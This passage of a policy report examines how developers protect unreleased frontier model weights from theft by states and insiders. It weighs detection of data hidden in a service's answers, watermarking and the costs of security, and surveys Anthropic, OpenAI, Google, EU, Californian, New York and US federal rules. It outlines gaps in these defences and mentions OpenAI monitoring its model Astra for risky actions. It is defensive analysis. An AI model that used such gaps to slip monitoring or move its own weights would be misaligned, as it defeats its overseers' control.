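The paper gives the false alarm rate as below 1% in one place and as 0.01% in another, a difference that would determine how much work the method creates for security staff. The check also covers only one route for stealing weights. It doesn't protect backups or training servers, or stop an administrator from copying the weights to a drive. The second server needs its own copy of the weights, which the developer also has to protect. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works for Anthropic, present the method as one part of a larger system that could help a developer move from SL3 to SL4.

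### Tracing a stolen copy

Brown and colleagues also tested watermarking, which Mistral had used in its leaked model Miqu. They made small changes to one layer of a model to store a label that could hold the time and place of origin, such as a particular data centre. Adding the label took a tenth of a second on one chip. They could still read it without errors after training the model further on 1.2 million tokens.

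They considered this the most promising of the three defences they tried. Another, training the model to be harder to compress, made the compressed file only 3% to 10% larger, which would delay the thief in the earlier example by less than a day. The third was to keep changing the weights in ways that don't affect the answers, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. The team found that an attacker could get around this for a single layer, although restoring a complete model was much harder.

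The watermark works better than these alternatives, but only at a different task, tracing where a leaked copy came from. It would be much less useful against a state that keeps its copy secret, because the developer needs the stolen file to read the mark. Brown and colleagues also didn't test whether a thief who knows about the watermark could remove it.

### What better security would cost

Rosen told the Financial Times that developers need to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and restrict what employees can access. These measures could also slow the development of new models, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026). The table compares the main options. Its last column, on how each option affects research, is a qualitative judgement because neither Rosen nor the papers on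 these defences measured that effect.

| Measure | What it makes harder | Main gap | Likely cost to research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people with access | Bribery, stolen logins | The remaining insiders | Moderate: more staff have to wait for others |
| Fewer copies | Theft from forgotten or weak systems | The remaining copies | Low for old versions, high for models that many teams need |
| Narrow interfaces | Copying by ordinary researchers | Flaws in the interface | Low for routine tests, high for work on a model's internals |
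| Confidential computing | Theft by administrators or cloud staff | Flaws in chips and approved software | Moderate: harder setup and repairs |
| Isolated networks | Remote hacking | Insiders, physical access, transfers in and out | High: no online tools, slow transfers |
| Limits on outgoing data | Fast theft over a network | Small files, slow theft, drives | Low for text, high for moving whole models |
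| Checking answers | Hiding data in a service's answers | Every other way out | Low: extra computing and some false alarms |
| Watermarks | Denying where a copy came from | Doesn't prevent theft | Very low |

The cheapest measures in the table are worth adopting almost regardless of how likely theft is. Deleting forgotten copies of the weights, for example, costs almost nothing and may remove the easiest target. The expensive measures matter most against states, but a company's own interests may not justify their cost.

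An invented example shows why. Suppose that strict security slows a company's research by 10%, so that a year's work takes

12 months ÷ 0.9 ≈ 13.3 months

The company has a six-month lead over its rivals and a 10% yearly chance of a theft that would wipe it out. If the new measures halve that chance, they save an average of

0.05 × 6 months = 0.3 months

of its lead, at a cost of 1.3 months. A company that cares only about staying ahead would not adopt them. The calculation leaves out the harm that a stolen model could do to everyone else, which the company mostly wouldn't have to pay for. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish named an "incentive problem" as one of the reasons why protecting weights is so difficult.

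Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concluded that the companies should be required to do much more. Rosen wanted the government to give them classified information about threats and expert help. The experts who spoke to Gekker and colleagues ranked partnerships between government and developers sixth in importance. One purpose of these partnerships would be to pay for security that no company could justify alone. When the experts ranked priorities by cost-effectiveness instead, the top six involved guidance, testing standards, planning and the exchange of information. No new hardware protection was in that top six, although two were among the ten most important priorities.

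A withheld model should be the easiest kind to protect well, but protecting it becomes harder when the company wants its own staff to benefit from it. Strict isolation would have prevented much of Anthropic employees' use of Mythos before its announcement.

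## Which laws and company policies protect a model before release?

Several rules now apply to a model's weights before release, but none of the main ones requires a developer to be able to keep out a determined state attacker. Most let the developer choose its own level of security. The rules also differ on when protection must start: at the beginning of training, when a test finds a dangerous ability, when staff start using the model, or only at release.

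### Why a late start matters

Company safety policies mostly rely on capability thresholds. The developer tests a model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and strengthens security if the model has it. By then the weights have been under weaker protection for some time, and upgrading security may prolong this.

Suppose that a thief has a 2% chance each month of stealing a model under ordinary security, and a 0.5% chance under stronger security. If the stronger security is there from the first day, the chance of a theft within a year is

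1 − 0.995¹² ≈ 6%

If the developer takes three months to test the model and finish the upgrade, the chance is

1 − 0.98³ × 0.995⁹ ≈ 10%

These numbers are invented, but in the second case more than half of the year's risk falls in the first three months, before the new protection starts.

A developer can close this gap only by acting before it has the test result. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began introducing the stronger ASL-3 protections in 2025 although its latest model didn't need them, because it expected that a coming model might. They were in place when it released Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise says that it applies security measures before a model reaches a threshold. But if a developer underestimates its next model, it will still introduce the protections too late.

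### What Anthropic promises

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ most for attacks by states.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic described the aim of ASL-3 security as being "highly protected against non-state attackers".

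The next threshold is for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. For these models, Anthropic promises protections "at least as strong as" ASL-3. It says the industry probably needs "security roughly in line with RAND SL4", which should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers, but that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following its recommendations for the industry.

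A third threshold concerns models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. Anthropic recommends security that keeps even teams backed by "top-tier states" from becoming much more likely to cause a catastrophe by stealing such a model. It again suggests roughly SL4, which seems too low for that aim, since RAND designed SL5 to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Anthropic's own plan at this threshold includes "moonshot" research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, but the company doesn't promise that the research will succeed.

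Anthropic says it split the policy because one careful company can't make the whole industry safe. It argues that if it stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. This is a better argument against a company pausing alone than against it securing its weights alone. Good security makes a company's model harder to steal whatever its rivals do, although the benefit shrinks if a rival has an equally capable model that is easier to steal.

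Two of the policy's promises depend on competitors. If Anthropic has a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence that nobody else will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and cannot make that argument. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that the policy contains "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, because Anthropic decides what counts as a good argument.

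Insiders are another gap. In May 2025, when it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or any employee working for a state. Previously, the only insiders it had excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. It reasoned that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from tricks that defeat the safeguards than from theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. The first argument is weaker than it looks, because a single employee who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model.

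Under its roadmap, Anthropic also aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The policy describes such goals as public targets rather than "hard commitments". It does require Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models, it must also publish an analysis within 30 days. The public could therefore learn about a dangerous model before its release, though probably after staff had started using it.

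### What OpenAI and Google promise

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI won't deploy it until OpenAI has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI requires safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, explains that "High" also triggers security controls, but that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to "Critical". Neither threshold corresponds to a RAND security level, so outsiders can't tell whether the controls are meant to stop a state from stealing the weights.

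The second threshold became relevant in practice with Astra, the model on which OpenAI paused some work in August 2026. OpenAI introduced monitoring for risky actions by Astra during training, evaluation and later use, and said it would recommend security controls to outside testers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and began preparing a new version of the framework. The case shows that a developer can act on a threshold before release, but OpenAI already had the model while it was still working out its safeguards.

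Google's current framework, from April 2026, introduced a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, describes the standard as RAND's SL2 with added protection against insiders and "well-resourced non-state actors". The added protection does not extend to states. The commentary welcomes the change but criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with little outside accountability.

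### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the developer to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text lists model theft among the threats to consider, but the Act does not specify what level of security is adequate.

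It is less clear whether this duty covers a model that never goes on sale. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's 2025 guidelines count a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run. A company that plans to sell a model would be unwise to leave it unprotected until launch, but one that keeps a model for its own staff could argue that the duty doesn't apply.

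Developers can sign the code of practice to help show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory sets a "security goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders, outsiders who don't work for a state, and any other attackers the company expects. Each company judges for itself whether to expect attacks from states. The code also lists measures to protect unreleased weights, such as encryption, restricted interfaces and a register of every device that holds the weights.

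Signatories may introduce these measures in stages as a model becomes more capable, so the timing problem can return. They don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. *Safety & Security Framework*, a sample policy based on the code, shows how a company could make the security goal concrete by requiring at least SL3 and specific protection for unreleased weights.

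The EU has the strongest inspection powers of the authorities discussed here. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories of the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions unreleased weights. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders, and how they manage catastrophic risks from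 internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a chapter on security and a section on reporting incidents to parties outside the company.

SB 53 doesn't specify how good a company's security has to be, so a company could comply by promising little and keeping its promise. A company that broke its own framework could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but a large developer would probably worry more about bad publicity, since $1 million is about 0.2% of the estimated cost of training Grok 4.

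Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign agency copied an unreleased model and used it quietly for spying, this part of the law would not require the developer to report it.

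New York's RAISE Act was broader when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. It required developers to write a safety protocol before deploying a model, with protections against "sophisticated actors". They also had to report a theft of weights within 72 hours if it gave clear evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The final version keeps the 72-hour limit, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers from January 2027. Because the changes follow California's definitions, developers may no longer have to report a theft that has injured nobody.

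### The US federal government

Federal policy used to address model weights more than it does now. In *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven developers promised the Biden administration that they would invest in safeguards against hackers and insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". That October, the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* told the government to make developers of the largest models report on their training plans and on how they protected the weights. This duty applied even to companies that only intended to build such a model, so it began earlier than any other rule considered here. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

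The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six companies signed on September 29, 2026, also covers models in training. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls are supposed to monitor what models can do, including in cybersecurity and biology, and to stop them from hacking other systems. Mascellino mentions no duty to protect weights from theft and no security level.

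The companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The companies could still include weight security in their January standards.

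The government also tests some models before release. In May 2026 it signed agreements to do so with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Officials can learn from these tests which models most need protection, but the tests don't protect the weights.

| Rule | Does it cover unreleased models? | Does it set a security level? | Who can inspect? | Must the developer disclose a theft? |
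|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes under the code; less clear under the Act if the model never goes on sale | No; "adequate" protection, with a goal the developer sets | The European Commission | Signatories of the code, within 5 days |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No; the developer describes its own practices | No routine inspection; the attorney general can sue | Within 15 days, but only if someone dies or is injured |
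| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | The 2025 bill required a protocol before deployment; the changes follow California | No | A new state office oversees developers | Within 72 hours, probably with California's condition |
| White House Accord | Yes, during training | No; the companies will set their own minimum standards | An auditor the company hires | No such duty in the published accounts |

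### Security before training

METR proposes that developers secure their weights before building more powerful models, which would directly address the timing problem. A regulator could ask a developer to forecast the most dangerous ability a planned model might have and to put matching security in place before training starts. To allow for surprises, the developer could prepare for a model one threshold above the forecast.

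The main objection to the rule is that developers would sometimes pay for protection the finished model turned out not to need, and any delay would help competitors who don't follow the rule. eWeek similarly says that OpenAI's measures for Astra may require a lot of computing power, tighter control of infrastructure and slower training. Applying the rule to all leading developers in a country would remove much of their disadvantage against domestic competitors, but not against foreign ones.

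### Help from governments

Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* proposed that governments work with AI developers as closely as they do with operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* told defence, security and intelligence agencies to help developers protect their work from hackers and insiders.

Such help usually comes with secrecy. In August 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported critics' fears that an unpublished federal framework could quietly determine which companies get a head start. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill that would put civilians in charge of oversight, said AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". There are good reasons to keep the details of a company's defences secret, but few apply to the general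 standard every company has to meet. A government could publish the standard and keep the inspection results confidential.

Closer cooperation could also concentrate power. An agency that helps guard a very capable model may want to use it before anyone else, and strict security leaves fewer people in a position to notice abuse. As a small example, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance could once read its complete risk reports, but since July 2026 its policy has only required the company to show them to at least 200 employees. The company said some information had become too sensitive to share so widely. The same policy recommends that, for models that can automate research, internal controls restrict even a company's chief executive. This would reduce the risk of abuse by a company's leaders if someone independent enforced the controls.

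### Mandatory minimum levels

A law could require RAND's SL3 for one class of models and SL4 for a more dangerous one. Developers would then know which standard to meet, and a company could no longer save money by choosing a weaker one than its rivals. But RAND's levels date from 2024, and a fixed list of measures can become outdated quickly. Anthropic stopped specifying such lists for future models because it found them "overly rigid".

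The alternative is to require a convincing argument that the risk is low, which is more flexible but harder to enforce. As a workable compromise, the law could name the attackers a developer must be able to stop, and independent testers could try to break in. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can limit AI development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Some security measures suit this approach well. For example, an auditor can count the people with access to the weights much more easily than judge whether a model has safe goals.

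Minimum security levels could slow down safety research and would heavily burden small companies. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a federal framework for the largest developers, with a threshold of $1 billion a year in spending on AI research and development. The company accepted that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on a model's abilities could make more sense.

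The same proposal would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, without California's condition that someone must first die or be injured. This would be a small burden on developers, since it requires a report and no new defences. However, a company might look less carefully for thefts if it had to report them, and a public report could show other attackers where it is weak. Making the reports confidential to a government agency would largely avoid helping attackers, but companies would still have a reason to look less carefully unless inspectors also checked how well they were looking.
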